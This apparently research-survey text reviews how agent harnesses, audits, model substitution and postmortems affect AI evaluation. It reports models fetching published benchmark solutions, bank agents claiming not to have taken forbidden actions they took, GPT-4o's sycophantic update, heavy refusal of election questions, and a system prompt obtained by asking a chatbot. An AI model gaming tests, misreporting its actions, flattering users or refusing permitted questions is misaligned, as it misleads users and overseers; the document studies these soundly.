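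Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that lists the tools, the rules for retrying and for trimming history, and the checks on output. The case for this proposal doesn't depend on the ratio being large. One objection is that everyone could use a standard harness instead. They reply that any standard harness will suit some models better than others, so the ranking would hold only for that harness. Another objection is that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers use the whole agent. They accept this for a company choosing a product, but argue that a benchmark meant to rank models has to separate them.

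*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of systems, running ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks. It gave credit for each completed part of a task. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. One reason, visible in the execution logs, is that Qwen repeatedly called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through Goose's command line instead.

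Yao and colleagues ran each combination once. Bjarnason and colleagues reran coding agents on 500 tasks and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to about 2 points on 274 tasks. With that much variation, the highest and lowest scores from seven runs of one unchanged system would differ by about 5.5 points on average. Partial credit may make the scores steadier than that, but some of the smaller gaps could still be mostly noise.

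Testing ten models partly makes up for the missing reruns. One harness, Nanobot, came last with six of the ten models (chance alone would predict one or two), so it probably is worse on these tasks. Without Nanobot, the gaps between harnesses for the three GPT-5.6 models shrink to about 3 points. A finding about a single pairing of model and harness lacks this kind of replication.

### Reruns as the yardstick

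Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether switching harnesses changes results more than rerunning the same harness does. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses that people already use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is deliberately simple, with one command-line tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code.

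The main tests used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, where a harness seemed most likely to matter, and four also attempted the other 447. The researchers blocked internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published solution in 71% of early attempts.

Each harness came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the remaining one. The table shows the number of hard tasks solved in each run for four of the models.

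| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

Liu and Han then counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. Most of the tasks that only one harness solved in the first run were not solved by that harness alone in the second. Models also tended to edit the same files regardless of harness.

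The two matching figures of 13% are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose a task's success rate is $p_1$ in one harness and $p_2$ in the other. The chance that a swap changes the outcome is higher than the average chance for a rerun by

$$(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If a new harness raised the success rate of every task by 10 percentage points, the share of changed outcomes would rise by only one point. The comparison is good at detecting a harness that turns tasks that always fail into tasks that always succeed, but it could easily miss a modest improvement across many tasks.

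Pass rates on the larger set are more informative. In eight of the 12 comparisons (four models, three pairs of harnesses), the 90% interval excludes a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points above mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For this pair of harnesses, each model's difference was also within 5 points, so the average is not near zero because differences larger than that canceled out.

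The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set show how a single run could have misled the researchers. In the first run, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Pairings that differed, and what they cost

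Some pairings did differ by more than reruns could easily explain. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of each model response. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode doesn't do this, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. When the researchers raised OpenCode's limit and repeated the affected tasks, its successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation, but the increase was not statistically significant.

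OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This was the largest of 21 differences between harnesses on those tasks, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. On the larger set, the same two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness, Claude Code, cost 3.2 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, OpenCode, in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other.

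A harness with a short system prompt can still be expensive to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but used the most tokens. It took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and an agent resends its growing history to the model at every step.

Liu and Han also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis. On spreadsheet editing, they could rule out differences of more than 2 points between harnesses. On data analysis, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. So for most of their models, the airline could reasonably choose among these three harnesses on price, though it would still have to check for a fault like the one that affected Qwen.

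### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because tests weren't rerun, which matters most when they are small. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved scores by up to four tasks out of 15, but rerunning one model-harness pair unchanged moved its score by two.

An uneven set-up can also look like a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the design in advance and made three attempts per question, but still had this problem. The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. The baseline harness had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, so the gap partly reflects the difference in tools. A software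 defect also stopped many of Opus's attempts in the other two harnesses. The 28-point figure leaves those attempts out, which is fair only if the defect affected easy and hard questions equally. Counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

The harness's effect also depends on the tasks. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the harnesses' average effects ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, while the models' averages spanned 27.2 points. On the scientific problems in *DeltaScience* (2026), moving one model to another harness raised its score by 11.0 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.4), about twice the gain from changing the model. Time limits explain only part of this increase, which was still 8.6 points without the runs that timed out.

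Weaker models may depend more on the harness, though this isn't a reliable rule. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Starace predicted the same pattern but found that Opus, the strongest Claude model in the test, gained the most from a structured harness on harder questions.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found that changing the harness had large effects on the scores of recent leading models. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. They scored one run per task, so Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands could be luck, but its drop of 17 tasks between harnesses is too large to be luck.

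The logs suggest why a harness can suit one model and not another. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 of its runs across two benchmarks hung on a command that never finished. GPT usually avoided this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept making the same malformed edit. Li and colleagues conclude that models usually try to repair their mistakes, so their success depends largely on whether the harness reports the failure in a form they can use.

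Large interactions between model and harness are therefore real, although many published harness gains are too small to trust without a rerun. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran each pairing three times on 570 cases, and the harness in which each model did better was the same in all three runs. It was the harness associated with the model's family for Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, and a general testing harness for GLM.

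### Compliance in a simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether the harness affects how well an agent follows rules. Four open-weight models handled 156 cases in a simulated bank, using five harnesses. In the pipeline, software first looked up the relevant facts, and then the model made one decision. In the tool loop, the model called tools step by step with the bank's manual in its prompt. The other three harnesses were variants of the tool loop. One made the model search for the policy, one added a long customer history, and one had the same model review each action and message before it went out. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done.

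| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the policy. Its fall of 11.5 points is statistically significant because both harnesses ran the same cases. The rankings are less certain, because the intervals for neighbouring models overlap and the test for an interaction gave *p* = 0.07. The intervals are probably also too narrow, since the 156 cases are 39 situations in four versions each. Huyut treats the changes in rank as a warning against relying on a single harness, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

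Adding the reviewer reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without increasing wrongful refusals. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, where the agent was right 66.7% of the time with or without the reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it probably made the same mistakes in counting days. A bank could check the limit with ordinary code in the harness, since code can count days reliably.

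Huyut scored the actions the agents took. In 26% of the violations, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it hadn't taken the forbidden action. For example, an agent would process a late withdrawal and then write that the deadline had passed. A test that checked only the conversation would have marked this as a correct refusal. The scripted customer's next message was written as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged such replies, so the true rate could be lower.

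### Changing one component at a time

A harness bundles many features, so swapping the whole harness doesn't show which feature mattered. Wang and colleagues also built a medical test harness with three parts that they could switch off separately. Without the part that summarises older history, Qwen3.6's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the history outgrew the model's input limit in 67 of 72 runs. They had lowered the limit so that this would happen often enough to study. The ordinary harnesses summarised history in only 2% to 5% of runs, so removing that feature from them would matter much less.

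The other two parts affected the models differently. Without a planning tool, GPT-OSS-120B's browser score fell from 0.18 to almost zero, while Qwen's didn't change. When the models had to search for tools before using them, Qwen kept making incorrect calls to the tools it found. On calculations, it got the same score but used three times as many tokens.

The system prompt is the easiest component to change. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) took prompts written for specific tasks and added general advice like that in prompt-writing guides, such as citing sources and outputting only what the user requested. The first version of the experiment tested two small models on 20 extraction items, 15 questions about supplied sources, and 15 instruction-following tests.

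| Task | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, with advice | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | Qwen 2.5 7B, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Answering from sources | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Following instructions | 53.3% | 66.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |

The advice helped both models follow instructions but made both worse at answering from sources. In both of its extraction failures, Llama wrapped the data in code formatting, although the new prompt told it not to. Each change in the table is a difference of only one or two items. All five repetitions gave identical outputs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes, but a different set of questions could have given a different result.

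Commey also tested the parts of the new prompt separately. A short system message alone changed nothing. Adding only the general rules to the user's message caused Llama's extraction failures but left its answers from sources unchanged. Those answers got worse only when the prompt included both the system message and the rules. A team that tested each edit separately and then released both would have missed this decline.

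A later version with 30 items per task found a much larger effect. When the general rules were in the user's message, Qwen passed 9 of the items that tested answering from sources, down from 26. But stricter instructions about the output format improved extraction for both models. Both models are small and old, so newer models may show effects of a different size. Because one edit can improve one task and damage another, the airline should rerun its whole test suite after changing a prompt.

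### What a swap can identify

When a chatbot scores five points below an API, the cause may be different model weights, any of the layers added around the model, or a layer that suits this particular model badly. Swapping the surrounding software while keeping the weights fixed rules out a change of model. Repeating the swap with several models shows whether the software affects them all alike. Reruns show how much of the gap is noise, and switching components off one at a time can locate the cause.

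Researchers can only be certain that the weights stay fixed if they run the model themselves, as Liu and Han did with their two Qwen models. If another company hosts the model, the tester should alternate between harnesses on the same day, so that an update or a busy server affects both.

Researchers can only swap software they can run. Nobody outside OpenAI can put another company's model into ChatGPT or switch off one of its filters, so outside testers still have to test ChatGPT itself to learn how it behaves. The airline can run these experiments because it owns its assistant's software. To decide whether to replace the model, the harness or both, it could test each combination of old or new model and old or new harness, asking every question twice. With 200 questions, the four combinations would produce 1,600 answers.

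## Outside audits of products in public use

Someone outside Amazon or Google can test the finished product only by typing into it and reading what comes back. Researchers call this a black-box audit. The auditor has to choose whose account to use and whether a person or a program enters the questions.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New account, or no account | Saved memories and past chats, which start empty | How the product treats people who have used it for years |
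| Scripted browser | Wording, timing, settings and network address | The treatment of ordinary visitors, if the site recognises the script |
| Manual entry | Wording, and settings if the tester is careful | Rare failures, because one person can enter only so many questions |
| Real users' own sessions | Wording only | The cause of any difference between users |

Auditors often combine these methods, for example by running a scripted browser without logging in.

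### A shopping assistant that needed the word "is"

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, works equally well for different dialects of English. The researchers took example questions that Amazon had published and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in steps, by removing capitals, removing punctuation and adding typos. They entered all 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's phone app, from a new account, and cleared the chat after each one.

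Rufus's answers were significantly less accurate for African American, Indian and Singaporean English than for standard American English. One notable cause was the omission of "is", which is ordinary grammar in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a specific product lacked the verb ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus got 25 of 36 prompts wrong because it searched for other products instead of answering from the product page. When the question included the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), it got 6 of 108 wrong.

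Those 36 prompts are probably nine sentences, each written at four levels of formality, so they provide less information than 36 separate questions would. But even if each sentence counted only once, chance would very rarely produce such a wide gap. The evidence on Chicano English is weaker because the program left many of those prompts unchanged. Harvey and colleagues also point out that software wrote the dialect versions. The results therefore concern text with certain grammatical features, and real speakers may write to a chatbot differently.

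Because entering prompts by hand is slow, Harvey and colleagues also built a replica by giving GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's. They sent the replica 1,620 prompts through the API. They classed an answer as "unsure" if it asked for clarification or said that information was unavailable. On the prompts that both systems received, this classification was the same for the replica and the real Rufus more than 90% of the time.

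That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often each system was unsure. If each were independently unsure on a random 5% of prompts, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. The replica also had no product catalogue, so testing it could not have shown that Rufus searches for other products when the verb is missing.

The researchers acknowledge that Rufus was a poor candidate for copying because Amazon built its own model and keeps the system prompt private. They consider Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot, a better candidate because its makers had named the model inside it and the researchers obtained a realistic-looking system prompt by asking the chatbot for it. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for numerical problems, so testers could not infer the real tutor's arithmetic mistakes from a replica's.

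### Answers that Google generated and then hid

A scripted browser can run more queries. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used one in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* to send Google 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care on 8 and 9 April 2025. An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes above the search results, and a featured snippet is a passage Google takes from one web page. The script ran from a New York address without a Google account, and a check from five locations found no significant differences.

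Google showed overviews for 84% of questions. On 322 pages it showed both an overview and a snippet, and human annotators judged about a third of these pairs inconsistent. Most of the inconsistent pairs gave different numbers (18.7% of all pairs) or had mismatches such as different conditions or levels of risk (11.8%). Only 1.8% of pairs flatly contradicted each other, for example on whether feta cheese is safe in pregnancy. The comparison can't show which answer was wrong, and a single pass can't show whether the conflict would persist after a reload.

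Only 11% of overviews advised the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues call this concerning but also note that nobody has established which questions need such advice. A question about how long baby acne lasts, for example, may not need it.

The audit also gave a rare view of an output filter. In the code of 157 result pages, the script found an overview that Google had generated but not displayed. About 16% of these hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. If a script had collected every overview in the code without checking whether it was displayed, about one in nine of the answers graded would have been text that no visitor saw.

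### Election questions in ten languages

Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, studied when chatbots refuse to discuss elections. They wrote 50 questions about the 2024 European Parliament election and 50 about that year's US presidential election, and prepared each question in ten languages. A script asked Microsoft's Copilot each question twice in each language, using Dutch network addresses, for a total of 2,000 queries.

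Copilot blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English but 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. Languages with fewer speakers tended to have lower block rates, but German had a lower rate than Polish, so the number of speakers doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The researchers also entered 20 questions in each of five languages by hand on the Gemini and ChatGPT websites. Gemini answered only 2% of them. ChatGPT answered most, but some of its answers were wrong, including a statement that voting in the European election is not compulsory in any member state. Stanusch and colleagues argue that consistent blocking is better than answering with such errors. However, they measured whether a chatbot refused, and a high refusal rate also means that people asking a harmless question about how to vote get no answer.

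Copilot's web page contained signs of a separate layer that blocked answers, and the uneven rates suggest that it worked better in some languages than in others. The researchers didn't send the same questions through an API, so they couldn't compare the website with a system that had less software around the model.

Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions in four languages. Copilot now blocked 30% of them in English, down from 90%, and 28% in Polish, down from 80%. The researchers discovered the change by chance. They ran the repeat by hand, whereas the main Copilot test had used a script, so the change of method may have contributed to the fall. With 50 questions per language, the repeat was large enough to detect a fall of 60 percentage points but could easily have missed a fall of 10. The rates in the four languages had also become more alike, at about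 30% each, so a regulator who checked only for equal treatment would have recorded an improvement.

### Paid and free tiers, without the accounts

People who pay for a chatbot may get a different model from people who don't. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) examined what this might mean for health advice. On 5 March 2026, a script sent three OpenAI models questions about 11 health topics, with and without a mention of a social media influencer. It repeated each combination 20 times, producing 1,320 answers.

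GPT-4o represented the free tier, GPT-5.2-chat the standard ChatGPT model and GPT-5.2-thinking the paid tier. The more capable models gave longer, more readable answers, but with a colder tone and higher bias scores. Mentioning an influencer made answers harder to read. None of the 1,320 answers met the recommended reading level for patient materials.

The experiment sent every question through the API rather than through free or paid accounts. It used Scherr's own system prompt, which asked for self-help strategies and three recommended websites. According to Scherr, GPT-4o had left the free tier on 13 February, three weeks before the test. The results therefore compare three models under one set of instructions. Testing the tiers would require real accounts of each kind, because plans can also differ in usage limits and fallback models.

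The bias scores also need caution. A small classifier estimated how well each answer matched labels such as "religion bias" and "length bias". The average scores for all six labels were between 0.65 and 0.72, even though health advice rarely mentions religion. The classifier may have been responding to some general feature of the text, so the scores would need checking against human judgements.

Scherr calculates that, for tone, the 1,320 answers give only about as much information as 29 independent ones, because answers on the same topic resemble each other. This figure is right for an overall average but probably too low for comparing models. Every model answered the same questions, so differences between topics largely cancel out, as in the paired comparisons of the airline's two prompts.

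### What changes in a real user's account

According to *PromptPET* (2026), ChatGPT builds an evolving profile of each person from past conversations and explicitly saved facts. An audit that uses an account with no history or saved facts misses the effect of that profile.

For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the API, where the model receives no history.

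Answers varied much more between real accounts than between API calls. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of answers from users' accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the answers users received included all four options. The researchers chose benchmark questions on which answers already varied through the API, so the effect on a typical question is probably smaller.

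The experiment didn't test the chat products with empty accounts, so it can't separate the effect of personalisation from the other differences between a chatbot and an API. Testing empty accounts would have shown how much each contributed to the 58-point gap. If the chatbots had named Tesla 40% of the time on empty accounts, personalisation would account for five points and the rest of the chat product for 53. If they had named it 90% of the time, personalisation would account for 55.

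A further experiment isolated the effect of history by adding it to API requests. The researchers ran 514 questions from the MMLU knowledge test for ten simulated users, some with old conversations placed before the question and others with a written profile. Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary API run. This is good evidence that adding personal context can lower accuracy, at least in the form the researchers used.

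They also report that for GPT-4o mini, adding old conversations produced at least one new answer (one absent from ten ordinary API runs) on 23% of questions. Some of these new answers are probably due to chance. An answer that the API gives 5% of the time has a 24% chance of being absent from the first ten runs and appearing at least once in the next ten. A second set of ten ordinary runs would have shown how many new answers to expect without personalisation.

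Simulated users can also be unrealistic. Their profiles usually made recommendations even more varied than those in real accounts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest using their data from real users to calibrate such simulations.

Auditors who recruit real users should record each user's memory settings, because users may not know them. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) found that personalisation changes the software ChatGPT writes, but only 12 of 20 participants were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

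Auditors who use empty accounts can show that a product fails for a new or signed-out user. They can also compare two wordings under equal conditions, as the Rufus audit did. They can't estimate how often established users encounter the failure, or assume that personalisation would only make it worse. These limits matter less if the airline's assistant stores nothing about its customers, because an empty session is then close to what every customer gets. If it reads their past bookings, the auditors need test customers with different histories.

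### How the model behind a name can change

Even a well-designed audit can go out of date without notice if the provider updates an alias, changes its routing or edits the system prompt. A company that hosts another developer's model can also quantise it, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time.

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Despite the title, they tested dated snapshots through OpenAI's API, not the ChatGPT website.

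In one test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite (not prime), so it would have scored almost 100% on a test of only composite numbers and about 2% on a test of only primes.

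The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, but the June version wrote about four, usually just the answer. Without the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6%, so the missing steps could explain about 24 of the 33 points that GPT-4 lost. Software that relied on that prompt would still have broken, even if the model's underlying ability had barely changed.

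Some of these changes were much larger than the ordinary variation between runs. On another task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version questions again, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time.

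ChatLog, an earlier project that Chen and colleagues cite, found smaller changes, mostly under 5% on common benchmarks. Later studies found that moral values changed across editions of 14 models and that the GPT-5 alias's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed in two months. But *A Calibrated Instrument* points out that none of these studies gives the smallest change it could have detected, so a report of "no change" is hard to interpret.

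### Statistical tests for a substituted model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a customer can tell that a provider has secretly replaced the advertised model. It tests several methods, mostly on models with published weights, which a tester can run locally for comparison.

| Test | Result | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | About 50% accuracy on quantised versions, no better than guessing | Quantise the model |
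| Ask the model what it is | Names the family or developer, rarely the size | Put another name in the system prompt |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantised version 77.8% | Send recognised test questions to the real model |
| Compare text at temperature zero | API and local outputs never matched exactly over 100 prompts | Not needed, since honest providers fail it too |
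| Compare token probabilities | Strongest software method, though hardware and software affect the values | Withhold the probabilities |

A more general test compares two whole collections of answers. Let *x* and *x′* be answers from the advertised model, *y* and *y′* answers from the API, and *k* the number of positions at which two answers contain the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is given by

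$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where *E* means the average. If both collections come from the same model, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two collections many times to see how large a value chance can produce.

A provider can weaken this test by using a substitute model for only some answers. If a share *q* of answers comes from the substitute, MMD² falls to *q*² times its value under full replacement, so at 20% substitution it is only 4% of that value. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantised model into the real model's output, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider.

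Honest providers also differ from one another, for example in their default temperature or system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. It measures how surprising each token in an answer is to the advertised model, using the negative logarithm of the token's probability. It then calculates

$$z = \frac{\text{total surprise} - \text{expected surprise}}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}$$

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 30 and the square root of the total variance is about 5.5, so *z* exceeds 3 if the total surprise is more than about 46. The test first finds the single temperature that best centres the scores of the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. The tester sets the alarm threshold by running the real model locally under a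 range of legitimate settings.

On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Once their thresholds also allowed for differences found among honest endpoints, the MMD test and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected nothing in the settings where the researchers compared them.

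*API-TAIL* can still miss a substituted model entirely. Using ordinary user settings, it caught 69% of cases when the substitute was an older Qwen model from one host, but when the same model came from its developer's own platform, it caught none, even with 400 requests. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check GPT or Claude. Testers would also struggle to work out what range of answers to expect from a genuine chatbot with hidden instructions and memory.

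Another solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3%, though the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The provider has to install it, and customers have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider.

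### Terms of service and access for auditors

Outsiders may not be allowed to repeat an audit. Terms of service that restrict automated browsing can apply even to good-faith research. The company can close an auditor's accounts, and a researcher may have no specific protection against a legal claim. Wang and colleagues, who compared APIs and chatbots, released their testing software with advice on staying within rate limits and the law, but this doesn't give anyone permission to use it.

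Regulators can demand more information than researchers can. Copilot is part of the Bing search engine, so the EU's Digital Services Act requires Microsoft to assess and reduce the risks it poses to elections. In 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft for internal documents and data on Bing's AI features. Microsoft's responses are not public, so outside teams can't use them to check a published audit.

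The argument for giving outside auditors wider access is that neither an API nor a website lets them vary one hidden part of the product at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that without this control, an auditor can't tell whether a change in behaviour comes from a new model or new instructions. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to supply anonymised or synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works. Cai and colleagues want providers to disclose exact model versions, including any quantisation.

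Companies have reasons to refuse some requests from auditors. Real user profiles are private even without names, and details of a filter could help people evade it. Technical access can also expose trade secrets. Cai and colleagues recount that several providers restricted a setting for adjusting token probabilities after researchers showed that people could use it to reconstruct the model's full set of scores. Those scores would also have helped auditors verify the model.

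These objections are strongest against giving auditors access to real profiles and model internals, and much weaker against labelling each answer with the version that produced it, providing a dated list of changes, supplying test accounts with invented histories, and letting auditors run scripts at a limited rate. Those last four measures would have resolved many of the doubts about the audits above. Auditors would still need to run some unannounced tests from ordinary accounts, because a company that can recognise an auditor can give that auditor a better version of the product.

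## Developers' reports of failures in live products

Developers have records that outside auditors lack, such as the version, server and instructions used to answer each message. After a serious fault, some developers publish an account of what went wrong, often called a postmortem. Postmortems are the most detailed public evidence of how a product can pass its tests and then fail in use.

Published postmortems are a selective record. A postmortem appears only if somebody noticed the fault and the company investigated it and chose to publish. Outsiders can't check the logs behind it, and nobody publishes a count of the updates that went well or the faults that went unnoticed. Postmortems can therefore show that a certain kind of fault can get past a certain set of tests, but not how often this happens.

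### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several training changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

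OpenAI tested the new version in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

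The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. But the A/B test was a weak check on this update. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users rate highly, and the test measured success partly by the same ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, both the training and the test will favour it. OpenAI's first, shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss later effects, since a user who enjoys compliments at first may distrust the product a month later.

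OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a part of the application outside the model, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began replacing the model with the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to announce small updates, having not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The cause is less certain than the timeline, because OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the training changes one at a time.

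### Three server faults in August 2025

OpenAI had changed GPT-4o deliberately, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes answers getting worse without any intended change to the models. Three overlapping faults in the software that runs the models caused the decline.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | New routing rules from 4 September |
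| Wrong configuration on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Bug in a fast method for finding the likeliest tokens | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest token sometimes disappeared from the options | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The third fault came from an attempt to fix an older one. In December 2024, engineers had found that the most likely token occasionally went missing at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between two number formats, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

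Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers do spot checks, and deployed to a small "canary" group. These checks did not detect the decline that users described. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades only the final answer can miss it. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported.

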